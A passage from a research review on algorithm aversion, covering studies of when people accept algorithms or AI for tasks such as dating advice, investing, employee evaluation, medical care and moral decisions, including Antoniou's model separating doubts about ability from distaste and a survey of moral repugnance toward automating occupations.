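Ads for a human adviser drew about four times as many clicks as ads for an algorithm when the advice was about dating, but only slightly more when it was about finance. A click doesn't commit anyone to following the advice, but it does show what people do when they don't know a researcher is watching. Advertising platforms also tend to show ads to users who seem likely to respond, so the four ads may have reached somewhat different people. Dating and finance also differ in ways other than objectivity, and those differences could explain part of the result.

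The other field study avoided this last problem by keeping to dating and changing the ad's wording. According to Boston University's research summary, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, more people clicked on the ad for algorithmic dating advice when it told them that "quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". Castelo and colleagues found that a similar change of framing made people think algorithms more reliable at recommending films. They suggest that marketers use this method, but whether employers or governments should use it is a separate question.

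Descriptions like these change the mood in which people read about a task, but they also give information, or what looks like information. Someone who reads that data is the best way to choose a partner now has a reason to expect a computer to be good at it. So the experiments show that people's view of a task can change easily, but the new view may be no more accurate than the old one.

### Making the machine seem more human

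If people resist algorithms because a task seems to need human qualities, giving the algorithm those qualities should help, but only for such tasks. Castelo and colleagues tested this by asking people to rely on an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Some participants also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

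Without the passage about art and emotions, reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 when the task seemed objective and 0.22 when it seemed subjective. With the passage, reliance was 0.40 and 0.36. The passage made almost no difference when the task seemed objective, but it raised reliance enough to close most of the gap when the task seemed subjective. Because the prediction itself was the same throughout, this is some of the best evidence that people compare the abilities they think a task needs with the abilities they think a machine has.

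Waytz and Norton found that a robot's face can have a similar effect. They showed 153 people pictures of two robots, one with wide eyes and a small chin and the other with more mature features. Most people thought the baby-faced robot was more capable of feeling, and 59% preferred it to the other robot as a replacement for humans in jobs such as therapist or preschool teacher. When a different group considered jobs such as data analyst or engineer, 63% chose the robot with the mature face.

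In another experiment with a different pair of robots, 86% of participants preferred the more emotional-looking one for jobs such as social worker. A small majority, 57%, also found that robot creepier, although this difference could be due to chance. People can apparently consider a machine suitable for a job and still feel uneasy about it. But participants had to pick one of the two robots, so none of these percentages measures how many would accept a robot therapist at all.

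The same habit of matching affects how people think about human workers. Waytz and Norton asked Americans to imagine that they were chief executives sending jobs abroad. Participants rated Germans as more robotic than Spaniards, and they preferred to send thinking jobs to Germany and feeling jobs to Spain. They made a similar distinction between Chinese and Australians, and between the English and the Irish. These are national stereotypes, and participants had no evidence about what the actual workers could do. Much of what people believe about machines may also rest on stereotypes. That would explain why the shape of a robot's chin can affect whether people want it to look after children, even though it has no bearing on what the software can do.

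### When people know the benefits and can refuse

Three experiments with 1,192 people in the UK give reason to doubt that task type largely determines whether people accept a machine, as the results above might suggest. In two of the experiments, participants imagined that an algorithm or a human expert was investing their money in the stock market. In the third, they imagined that an algorithm or a human expert was choosing a date for them on a dating site. They read that the algorithm and the expert used the same extensive data. The researchers also varied the expected benefit (a return of 2% or 20%, or a match of 57% or 92%) and whether participants could turn the decision down.

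If dating is a human task, people should have accepted an expert's choice of date clearly more readily than an algorithm's. Average acceptance on a 7-point scale was 4.58 for the expert's choice and 4.20 for the algorithm's, a gap of 0.38. Acceptance was 1.14 points higher for a 92% match than for a 57% match, and 0.94 points higher when people could refuse. Participants in the dating experiment showed no significant preference when asked whether they would use the expert or the algorithm. The only significant gap on that question was in one of the finance experiments, where the expert led by 0.47 points. The small preferences for a human therefore did not follow the division between objective and subjective tasks.

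The researchers concluded that people have little general aversion to algorithms and care mainly about benefits and control. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) likewise found no systematic preference for human answers when people evaluated responses to objective and subjective economic questions.

Task type may still matter, though. A dating site that announces a 92% match presents compatibility as measurable, much as the reworded dating ad did, so participants may have accepted the algorithm because the task no longer seemed very subjective. The effect of benefits was also large partly because of the numbers chosen. An investor ought to care more about earning 20% instead of 2% than about who picked the shares, and a smaller difference in returns would probably have had a smaller effect.

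The experiments show that the gap can be small when people know what they stand to gain and believe that the human and the machine have the same information. Most studies of task type leave participants to guess at both. Participants may then use the type of task to judge how well a machine will do, and rely on it less when they have better evidence.

The result for control is harder to interpret. In one finance experiment, people who could not refuse the decision were less willing to use the algorithm than the expert (4.29 against 5.07), while those who could refuse it were about equally willing to use either. The first group resembles employees, who can rarely refuse. But this was the only significant result among 18 tests for such combined effects, and chance alone would produce about one.

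### Whether the labels explain anything

A more basic objection is that the classification may only restate what it is supposed to explain. In Lee's pilot survey, a human task was in effect one that people expect a human to do better, so it is unsurprising that they trust humans more with such tasks. The ranking of thirteen tasks cannot resolve this, because those ratings also measure perceived capability. Even Waytz and Norton's second experiment has this problem to some extent, since one of the three statements used to calculate its comfort score was that giving the tasks to robots would be effective.

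Anyone who switches between two definitions of a human task can fit the theory to any result, as face identification shows. If a human task is one that people do by intuition, face identification is a human task, and the theory wrongly predicts that people will prefer a human for it. If a human task is one that people think humans do better, face identification is mechanical and the prediction is correct, but under this definition it would have been correct whatever people had answered.

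This objection doesn't apply to the experiments that changed a task's description, because the researchers decided beforehand which version was objective or emotional rather than asking participants who would do better at each. When people accepted the machine more readily in one version, the description must have caused the difference. It probably changed what people believed about the machine's ability, since Castelo and colleagues found that people think algorithms lack the abilities that subjective tasks require. This explains where beliefs about a machine's ability come from, but it explains little to add that people trust a machine less with a task when they think it is worse at that task.

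Acceptance also depends on more than perceived capability. Lee's pilot participants expected an algorithm to be better than a manager at assigning maintenance work. If capability were all that mattered, people should have rated the algorithm higher for work assignment. But in the larger replication by Langer and colleagues, whichever of the six names the machine was given, the manager averaged higher on both fairness and trust, though often by too little to rule out chance. The pilot was small, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that people want something from a manager besides a good assignment of tasks.

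Castelo and colleagues found that people were less ready to believe that an algorithm outperforms humans when the task seemed subjective, even after seeing evidence that it does. This doubt can be reasonable. If people disagree about what makes a good romantic partner, for example, it is unclear what the algorithm has done better, and a sceptic can ask who chose the measure of performance.

A fairer test of the classification would use two groups of people. One group would rate tasks on separate features, such as how measurable the result is, how much feeling the work takes and whether it involves judging a person. The other group, without seeing those ratings, would say whether they accept a machine for each task. The classification would help explain acceptance if the first group's ratings predicted the second group's answers.

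Researchers would also have to repeat the test in different countries, because most of the evidence comes from only a few. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of perceived fairness, of which 23 took place in the United States and only one each in China and South Korea.

Some recent surveys ask about people's reasons separately. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) offers respondents several reasons for not wanting AI to do a task, including the need for empathy, the personal nature of the activity, the consequences of errors and the pleasure of doing it oneself. Separating these reasons is useful because two people might both call writing a wedding speech a human task for different reasons. One might expect the software to write a bad speech, while the other might think the speech should come from him however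 good the software is.

The view that a decision needs human judgment is easy to confuse with the view that it should not be left to AI. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), a study of how people divide tasks between themselves and AI, puts both views in one category of answers. Better software might answer the first objection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the decision should not be left to AI at all.

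## Doubts about ability and objections of principle

A call centre worker who objects to software that grades her calls may expect it to get the grades wrong. Or she may think software shouldn't grade her, however accurate it is. She would probably rate it low for fairness and trust either way, so a reader can't tell from her rating which objection she has.

An employee who objects to being graded by software may doubt its ability or object on principle, and her employer would need to know which. Evidence that the software is accurate should in time remove a doubt about ability, but not an objection of principle, which she would hold even if she assumed that the software graded better than a manager. For instance, someone who finds being judged by a machine demeaning has no reason to mind it less because the machine makes fewer errors.

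Economists make a similar distinction when they study discrimination. An employer might refuse to hire women because he believes, rightly or wrongly, that they do worse work, or because he dislikes working with them. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg published a model of gender discrimination in 2019, and Antoniou extended it to algorithms.

### Separating belief from distaste

In Antoniou's model, an evaluator looks at a piece of work by a human or an algorithm and decides whether to accept it. The evaluator can't observe its true quality, q, but has a prior belief about the average quality of work from that source, μ. The evaluator also forms an impression of this piece of work, s (for "signal"), which equals the true quality plus random error.

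The belief and the impression each have a precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precision of the belief, τq, is high when the evaluator expects quality to vary little from one piece of work to the next. The precision of the impression, τη, is high when the work is easy to check. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, the evaluator takes an average that gives more weight to whichever is more precise:

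expected quality = (τq·μ + τη·s) ÷ (τq + τη)

The evaluator may also dislike using work from this source. The model treats this distaste as a cost, c, so that accepting the work is worth q − c and rejecting it is worth nothing. The evaluator therefore accepts the work if its expected quality is at least c:

(τq·μ + τη·s) ÷ (τq + τη) ≥ c

Multiplying both sides by τq + τη, subtracting τq·μ and dividing by τη gives the weakest impression that is still good enough:

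s ≥ c + (τq ÷ τη) × (c − μ)

Suppose τq is 1 and three people evaluate an algorithm's work. The first has neither doubts nor distaste, the second expects below-average work, and the third expects average work but dislikes using an algorithm. The table shows how good an impression each needs.

| Evaluator | Hard to check (τη = 1) | Easier to check (τη = 4) | Quality fully visible |
|---|---|---|---|
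| Neither (μ = 0, c = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubt only (μ = −0.5, c = 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Distaste only (μ = 0, c = 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The doubter's extra demand shrinks as the work becomes easier to check, and it disappears once the quality is fully visible, because the doubter no longer needs to rely on a prior belief. The person with distaste always needs an impression of at least 0.5, however easy the work is to check.

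Even so, the demand from distaste also falls at first, from 1.0 to 0.625. A vague impression moves the expected quality only part of the way, so it has to be very good to raise the expected quality to 0.5. Antoniou treats the effect of distaste as constant, which is true of the gap in expected quality but not of how often people accept the work. If the algorithm is as good as a human, the first evaluator accepts half of its work. The person with distaste accepts 24% when the work is hard to check, 29% when it is easier and 31% when the quality is fully visible. A gap that narrows as checking gets easier could therefore come from either source, and only a gap that remains when everyone can see the quality has to come from distaste.

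In this model, good enough work can also outweigh distaste, so someone with a c of 0.5 will still accept excellent work from an algorithm. No finite value of c can represent the objection of a person who would refuse the work whatever its quality.

### Why subjective tasks give beliefs more room

If a program assigns maintenance checks badly, machines break down and people notice. If it evaluates an employee badly, the mistake may be hard to detect, since two experienced managers could disagree about the same employee. In the model, τη is therefore lower for the evaluation, and people rely more on what they already believe about the source. In the example above, the prior belief gets half the weight when τη is 1 but only a fifth when τη is 4.

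Someone who doubted algorithms equally on every task would therefore still treat them worse on subjective tasks. Castelo and colleagues give a different explanation, that people think algorithms lack the abilities such tasks require. Both could be true, but the first can't explain much of what Lee found, because her readers saw no results for either kind of task and had little except their beliefs to go on in all four scenarios. It is more relevant to people who live with a system for months and see what it does.

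The prediction that doubts fade also depends on people updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as Antoniou points out. The participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues did not seem to do so, since they became less willing to use a model after watching it forecast better than they did.

### A test with economics questions

Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 on 349 people in the UK. Each read five answers to economics questions and judged whether each answer was correct. They received £1.50 for taking part and 50 pence for each correct judgement.

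About half of the participants had objective questions, such as whether a government should abandon a newly built airport for a different one, given the costs and earnings of each. The others had subjective questions, such as whether limits on rent would ease a city's housing crisis within five years. The subjective questions also had official answers, based on a 70% consensus among academic economists. Everyone with the same questions saw the same answers, three right and two wrong. Some participants were told that these answers came from human economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest were told nothing about the source.

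Antoniou expected people to accept fewer of the chatbots' answers on the subjective questions, but expected no meaningful difference on the objective ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that participants judged correct, calculated from Antoniou's regression results. A perfect judge would have marked 60% of the answers correct in every group.

| Source | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
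|---|---|---|
| Human economists | 44.1% | 59.4% |
| AI chatbots | 45.3% | 56.8% |
| No source given | 33.7% | 53.3% |

On the subjective questions, people accepted economists' answers 2.6 percentage points more often than chatbots' answers, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Its rough 95% interval runs from −4 to 9 points, which rules out a large preference for the economists but not a modest one. Antoniou calculates that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate difference.

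On the objective questions, the gap between economists and chatbots fell within the limit Antoniou had set in advance for calling two results equivalent. That limit was fairly generous, corresponding to 15 percentage points. People accepted 10 to 12 points more of the objective answers when they knew the source, but it hardly mattered whether the source was economists or chatbots.

The experiment may not have varied what it was meant to vary. The objective questions should have been easier to check, yet participants judged 1.18 fewer answers correctly on them than on the subjective questions. Between 33% and 53% of participants thought each objective answer was right, so opinion was divided on all five. Several of these questions are likely to mislead people who haven't studied economics. Unless participants were confident in their mistakes, the objective questions probably gave them a less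 precise impression than the subjective ones did, the opposite of what was intended.

The experiment also gave participants little opportunity to express distaste for chatbots. In the model, people who accept an algorithm's work have to put up with using it, whereas participants only had to say whether an answer was right, and they lost money if they rejected good answers out of distaste. The results are therefore better evidence about beliefs than about distaste. They suggest that British adults in 2025 did not think chatbots were much worse than economists at answering economics questions.

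Antoniou suggests that aversion may appear mainly when people hand over a decision and could regret it. Economists may also be an unusual comparison, if the public doesn't trust them much. People who said they trusted algorithms accepted more of the chatbots' answers, but Antoniou tested this only among participants who saw chatbot answers, so trusting people may accept more answers from anyone.

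### Doubting one verdict and not the other

People may doubt a machine's ability to reach one conclusion but not the opposite one. Basu, Dennis and colleagues studied investment experts in *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, using two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews. AI advice against investing significantly influenced the experts, but AI advice in favour had no significant effect.

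The experts judged investments using both explicit and tacit knowledge. They believed AI could use explicit knowledge well but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge. Because a project can fail on explicit criteria alone, they thought the AI could be right to reject one. But a project had to do well on both explicit and tacit criteria to deserve investment, and the experts didn't think the AI could assess that. When it recommended a project, they assessed the tacit criteria themselves and often disagreed with the recommendation.

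Basu, Garimella and colleagues had already reported a similar pattern in *Human Decision Making in AI Augmented Systems* (2021), using data from ICObench, a website that rated initial coin offerings, in which startups raise money by selling crypto tokens. An AI agent first rated each of 2,783 projects using observable facts about, for example, the team and the marketing. Human experts, who could see that rating, then scored the team, the vision and the product. They tended to accept low ratings but to judge highly rated projects for themselves. Only about 18% of the projects had a token that was still trading a year later, so it made sense for busy experts to drop weak projects quickly and spend their time on the rest.

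Ratings from a website can't show whether an AI's advice influenced an expert, because both may give a low score to a project that is plainly bad. The randomised experiments are better evidence that the advice itself had an effect. Experts were more persuaded by warnings than by recommendations when the advice came from an AI, but they did not show the same asymmetry when it came from a human. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that the experts were more afraid of losing money than keen to make it, since that would make warnings from either source more persuasive.

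Distaste alone would not explain this pattern either, since someone who dislikes taking advice from AI should discount all of it. The experts' doubts depended on what knowledge each verdict required, which is a finer distinction than the one between mechanical and human tasks. Similarly, a hospital recruiter might accept software's rejection of a nurse who has no licence, but doubt its prediction that another will be kind to patients.

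The experts' approach works only if failing the explicit criteria is enough to justify rejection. A brilliant idea might make up for a thin description of the team, but an expert who accepts the AI's rejection will never find out. Basu and colleagues warn that treating the two kinds of advice differently may introduce systematic bias. In hiring, that bias would hurt good applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected.

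### Jobs that people would keep from a better machine

In *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley looked for both sources of resistance across the American labour market. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises their survey. In it, 2,357 American adults rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations, saying whether they would support using AI in each one, first with its abilities at the time and then with much better ones.

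In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each person read the official titles and descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. For each occupation, they said whether AI should help workers with the core tasks and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again, this time imagining an AI that could outperform humans in the job at a much lower cost.

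With AI as it was, a majority of raters supported full automation for 30.0% of the 940 occupations. With the imagined AI, the figure rose to 58.3%, or about 548 occupations. These are percentages of occupations, not of Americans who support automation. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance comes from doubts about performance, which should fade as AI improves.

The researchers measured objections of principle separately, with a scale of "moral repugnance". Economists and sociologists use this term to explain why some trades, such as the sale of organs, stay off-limits even though buyers and sellers could both gain. Participants responded to seven statements about each occupation. One ruled out machines for the job however good AI gets, and another was about feeling betrayed on learning that someone was using AI in it. The average of the seven answers gave a score from 1 to 7.

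*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, lists the scores for ten occupations.

| High-scoring occupations | Score | Low-scoring occupations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
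| Administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The low-scoring jobs fit the idea of a mechanical task well. A biostatistician's work is far harder than a file clerk's, but people's objections to a machine doing either are about equally weak. Most of the high-scoring jobs involve caring for people or understanding them.

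Athletes are an exception that helps explain objections of principle. Nobody doubts that a machine could throw a ball faster than a person, but spectators want to see what people can do, so a better machine would not satisfy them. Administrative law judges are the most relevant case for public services, because they rule on matters such as benefit claims. Much of their work is applying written rules to documents, yet people found the idea of AI doing it almost as repugnant as the idea of an AI therapist.

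Friis and Riley counted an occupation as morally repugnant if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average score lay above 4, the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as permissible if the whole interval lay below 4, and as ambivalent if the interval included 4. About 12% of the occupations, or roughly 113, were repugnant by this rule.

That percentage depends partly on the size of the survey. With only about 25 raters per occupation, the intervals are wide. If individual scores for an occupation had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, for example, its average would have to be above about 4.7 to qualify. More raters would move some of the ambivalent occupations into one of the other two groups, so the true number of jobs to which people object on average could well be higher.

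Friis and Riley describe the repugnant occupations as categorically off-limits, but an average above 4 is compatible with a sizeable minority who wouldn't mind. The scale also can't explain why people refuse a superior machine, because one of its statements measures that refusal more or less directly.

### What people can imagine

Even with a better and much cheaper AI, about 42% of the occupations lacked majority support for automation. Only 12% counted as repugnant, so at least 30%, or some 280 occupations, lacked majority support without being clearly repugnant. Some people may have been thinking of the workers who would lose their jobs, which is neither a doubt about ability nor a feeling that the work is sacred. Others may not have believed that the AI would be better.

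The question's premise is much easier to imagine for some jobs than for others. It is easy to picture software that files documents faster than a clerk, but hard to say what it would mean for software to outperform a priest at comforting a widow. Someone who thinks comfort must come from a person who feels something will probably reject the premise and answer "no" anyway. That answer looks like an objection of principle in the data, but it also reflects a belief that software can't do the job.

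There are also reasons to be cautious about the rise from 30% to 58%. Participants answered about current AI first and superior AI second, so they could see what had changed and may have felt that their answer should change too. The imagined AI was both better and much cheaper, so the lower cost may have persuaded some people. Most importantly, the question removed every doubt about performance in a single sentence. Real evidence arrives slowly and people argue about it, so support is unlikely to rise as smoothly as AI improves.

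De Mello and colleagues asked opponents of AI more directly whether anything would change their minds. According to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a majority said their view would stay the same even if AI proved safe and beneficial. This doesn't contradict Friis and Riley, because a majority of opponents may be a small part of the public. People may also be wrong about what would persuade them, particularly when they have to imagine the evidence.

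People's behaviour suggests that they meant their moral objections, at least to some extent. A rise of one standard deviation in how strongly people moralised AI went with a 42% drop in their use of it. The researchers had recorded these moral views up to 573 days before the behaviour, which makes it less likely that people made up a principle to justify a habit, though something else, such as their politics, could have influenced both their views and their use of AI.

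De Mello and colleagues also found that people's moral views about AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions were correlated strongly enough to reflect one general attitude. This is compatible with the large differences between clergy and file clerks, because de Mello and colleagues compared people, while Friis and Riley compared jobs. Some people can object to AI more than others do in every role, even if everyone objects more to an AI priest than to an AI clerk.

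An occupation may be too broad a unit of analysis. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they used generative AI for, and why. Some of their reasons concerned AI's abilities, such as inaccurate output or missing local knowledge, while others concerned moral principles, such as honesty. Several participants considered AI morally acceptable for some tasks in their own job but not for others. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole thing, because "That wouldn't be my contribution." Someone in marketing would use AI to extend an existing promotional image but not to make an entire show poster.

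These people were deciding how to do their own work, and none was subject to a machine's decision. Still, the same may be true of jobs like the administrative law judge's. From a survey about the whole job, we can't tell whether people object to software checking that a claim is complete, or only to software deciding it.

### How much better a machine would have to be

In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) plan to measure the size of people's objections instead of asking only whether people object. They designed a survey of about 1,500 American adults, each of whom considers either AI judges or autonomous weapons. In one version the AI acts alone, and in the other a human authorises its decisions or can override them.

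Chan and Kurtis first ask participants to choose between the present system and the AI when the outcomes are the same. They then offer improvements of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and go up to 100% for anyone who still refuses. They do this separately for performance, equal treatment of different groups, and cost. Friis and Riley had combined cost and performance in one question. In Antoniou's model, the smallest improvement a person accepts is an estimate of c. A person who needs only 1% may just see no reason to change a system that works equally well, while someone who refuses every offer on every measure is the most likely to object on principle.

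Participants can also back their answers with money. The researchers have set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against the kind of AI in question. Participants can cancel, reduce, keep, increase or double the donation, and the researchers will carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. That person gets a bonus of 75 cents for leaving the donation unchanged, 50 cents for changing it by half and nothing for cancelling or doubling it. Someone who doubles the donation therefore gives up a small possible bonus to oppose the AI, whereas giving a rating requires no such sacrifice.

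Autonomous weapons are a useful case because one might expect objections to them to be as firm as any. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that observational studies often find opposition, but experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the context. Many of those experiments used terrorists as the targets, which may have raised approval. The survey by Chan and Kurtis could show how many people would refuse at any level of performance, if respondents believe the improvements they read about. The researchers scheduled it for the second half of May 2026 and have not yet published results.

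## Fairness to the individual: circumstances, dignity and bias

Suppose software grades call centre staff more accurately than their managers do, and gives one worker a low grade for the month her father was dying. The grade may describe her calls correctly, and the software may be right about nearly all her colleagues. She can still complain that nobody asked why her calls were worse than usual. Her complaint is about how she was graded, and making the software more accurate on average would not resolve it.

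Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people want decision-makers to treat everyone consistently, keep personal bias out and use accurate information. People also want respectful treatment and a chance to put their own case, which researchers call voice.

People tend to see machines as consistent and unbiased, but they doubt that a machine can give them a voice or treat them with respect. In a German and American experiment that Starke and colleagues review, participants rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for personableness. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tried out standard survey questions about justice on decisions made by computers. They dropped a question about voice, which asked whether people had been able to express their views and feelings. Testers found it hard to interpret, partly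 because the cases were hypothetical and partly because it seemed to assume that people were dealing with a human.

Accurate information is harder to classify. A record of short calls and poor customer ratings can be entirely correct and still mislead someone who doesn't know about the worker's father.

### Information that does not fit into numbers

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, argue that people expect algorithms to assess employees only on what can be counted, and to misinterpret those numbers without context. In the first of their five studies, 199 online workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half of its workforce. Either the division managers or an algorithm chose the employees, taking "a variety of factors" into account. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and guessed what it was based on. The ratings below are on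 7-point scales, and the last row is a count.

| Participants' judgment | Managers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the decision | 4.92 | 4.21 |
| Use of measurable factors, such as hours worked | 5.00 | 5.07 |
| Use of personal qualities, such as leadership | 5.43 | 4.53 |
| Number of factors considered | 5.98 | 7.46 |

Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less consideration to personal qualities, although nobody had told them which factors either used. The gap in perceived fairness was about the same for promotions as for layoffs, so people were not just reacting to bad news from a machine.

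In the second study, Newman and colleagues did tell participants which factors counted. They described a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay to 1,654 employees of a large private university. The employees already knew that changes were coming, which made the story believable. Some read that a human resources team would run the process, and others read that an algorithm would. The process used either personal qualities, such as leadership skills and potential for growth, or measures such as hours worked and project completion.

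The gap between the human team and the algorithm was only 0.17 points (3.52 and 3.35), far smaller than the 0.71 in the first study. The choice of factors made a slightly bigger difference of 0.28 points (3.58 for personal qualities and 3.30 for measures). Employees apparently dislike having their hours counted, whether by people or by an algorithm. Only about 16% of the staff the researchers contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

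Telling people that the algorithm considered leadership did not close the gap, so they were not objecting only because they assumed it ignored leadership. Newman and colleagues argue that people doubt an algorithm can make sense of such qualities even when it has the information. Their fourth study supports this. They described a performance review to 197 students in which employees record a video about their achievements and the problems they faced, so that the reviewer can put the figures in context. Although the manager and the algorithm had the same material, the students rated the manager's review fairer, at 4.35 against 3.87, and agreed more strongly that the algorithm would reduce them to a number and lose information about them. People seem to value a chance to explain themselves less when they think the reviewer will not understand the explanation.

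This reply also allows the theory to explain either result. If the gap closes when people learn what the algorithm considers, it can be attributed to missing information, and if it stays open, it can be attributed to people not believing what they read. Measuring those beliefs in the same survey as fairness does not settle whether disbelief explains the gap, because someone who dislikes the algorithm for another reason may rate it lower on every question.

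In the fifth study, 213 students expected to record a job interview, with the best performers shortlisted for real opportunities. Students who knew little about the evaluation thought a human evaluator and an algorithm were about equally fair. Others read what the evaluator would look for, including past accomplishments, insightful ideas, posture and tone of voice. This information raised the human's fairness rating but not the algorithm's, putting the human half a standard deviation ahead.

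By contrast, extra detail lowered the manager's rating in the German study by Pomrehn and Wehner. This may be because the detail listed measurements such as speech rate, while Newman and colleagues also mentioned what candidates had done and thought. People may like hearing that a human evaluator will consider their ideas but dislike hearing that he will measure how fast they speak. This is only a guess, since the studies also measured different things.

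### Patients who think their case is unusual

People have a similar worry about medical care. In 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed that patients resist medical AI because they see their own case as special and expect a machine to treat them like everyone else. The researchers call this concern "uniqueness neglect". According to NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, patients see care from AI as standardised.

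Several of their experiments fit this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and it disappeared when the AI offered care personalised to the patient's condition or when the care was for somebody else. The last result makes the explanation hard to apply to the workplace studies, because the people who read about Jayln's evaluation objected to the algorithm on behalf of a stranger. Perhaps readers picture a named employee in enough detail to worry about his circumstances, but don't do the same for an unspecified patient.

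Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge also measured how much the preference for a human provider matters compared with accuracy and cost. Participants repeatedly chose among three providers that differed in type (human or automated), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). From these choices, the researchers calculated how much each feature raised or lowered a provider's appeal. The scores were −29.78 for being automated, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020) concludes that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second.

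The ranking depends on the options offered. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and would surely have mattered more if one provider had been right 60% of the time and another 95%. Participants also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 52.23 in the score for being automated. If the scores followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the automated provider.

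Three other experiments in the series led to a dispute. Participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or AI, and rated their preference on a 7-point scale where scores above 4 favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed to the average scores when the AI had the better record.

| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
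|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, so participants preferred a better AI to a worse human. The original article took the same data as evidence of resistance, because participants preferred a better human by a wider margin. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people see the use of AI in medicine as a disadvantage, which better performance or a lower price can outweigh, and not that people always reject it.

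Accuracy also mattered in a newer survey, described by NEJM Clinician, in which 3,000 American adults imagined that an AI had diagnosed their rash and chose between two versions of the visit. Accuracy outweighed every other feature, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), though a clinician's presence also made people more likely to choose a visit. Every version involved AI, so the survey doesn't show how many people would have asked for a doctor instead.

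Uniqueness neglect helps explain why a good record does not reassure everyone. A figure of 87% describes patients in general, so someone who believes that her body works differently from other people's can accept it and still doubt that it applies to her. She may also think, rightly or wrongly, that a doctor would notice the difference.

### Judging one person by other people's records

Binns and colleagues asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases. In each, a computer had made an unwelcome decision about someone, such as refusing a loan or promotion, withholding the cheapest car insurance, or freezing a bank account. One participant objected that the system was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another thought it unfair to compare an employee statistically with other people, because "he isn't the same person".

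These participants had different complaints. Some found the use of a machine insulting in itself. When a computer turned an employee down for promotion, one remarked sarcastically that this would make him feel valued, and another felt there was no "sense of negotiation". These complaints are about respect and having a say. The complaint about percentages is that a decision about one person should not be based on how strangers behaved in the past, however politely someone delivers it.

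Participants were more willing to accept a refusal if it was based on something the person could control. One had little sympathy for a driver who had caused accidents, and another approved of a loan refusal in which the applicant was told how much more he would need to earn. But they objected to decisions based on a person's sex or birthplace, which nobody chooses.

The researchers also tested whether the style of explanation matters. In one case, Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, did not qualify for the cheapest insurance. In one version, the insurer told her about Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year. Other versions described which facts had counted most, how the person's details would have to change to get a different result, or how often the system had made such decisions about people of the same age or sex. When 65 people saw all four styles side by side, they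 gave the lowest fairness ratings to the comparison with a past customer, which most openly judges one person by another. But when 325 people each saw a single style or no explanation, the style made little difference. Most people receive one explanation for one decision, so the second result is probably the better guide to ordinary life.

None of these studies included a human decision-maker, so the interviews show what people dislike about decisions based on group records, but not whether they would mind less if a person made them. An insurance clerk with a printed table would also have judged Sarah by what happened to drivers like Claire. A manager who says he has seen employees like this before is generalising from a much smaller sample, though his generalisation may be harder to see.

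### Moral decisions

People may object to a machine making moral decisions even if it has every relevant fact, because they think it lacks a mind. Bigman and Gray argue this in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), which reports nine studies. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and this aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. On this view, nobody can properly weigh a patient's pain against his chance of survival without some idea of what pain is. The aversion persisted even when the decisions turned out well, so it may not be mainly about mistakes.

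In *Rage against the machine* (2018), Gogoll and Uhl let participants delegate a task that would affect a third party, and asked impartial observers to judge the choice. People were reluctant to delegate to a machine, and observers were rather critical of those who did. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained this. The researchers suggest that people may simply be averse to using machines in moral matters, though ruling out a few explanations doesn't establish that one. The observers' criticism also points to a reason unrelated to minds, since someone who hands over a decision about another person can look as if he is avoiding responsibility for it.

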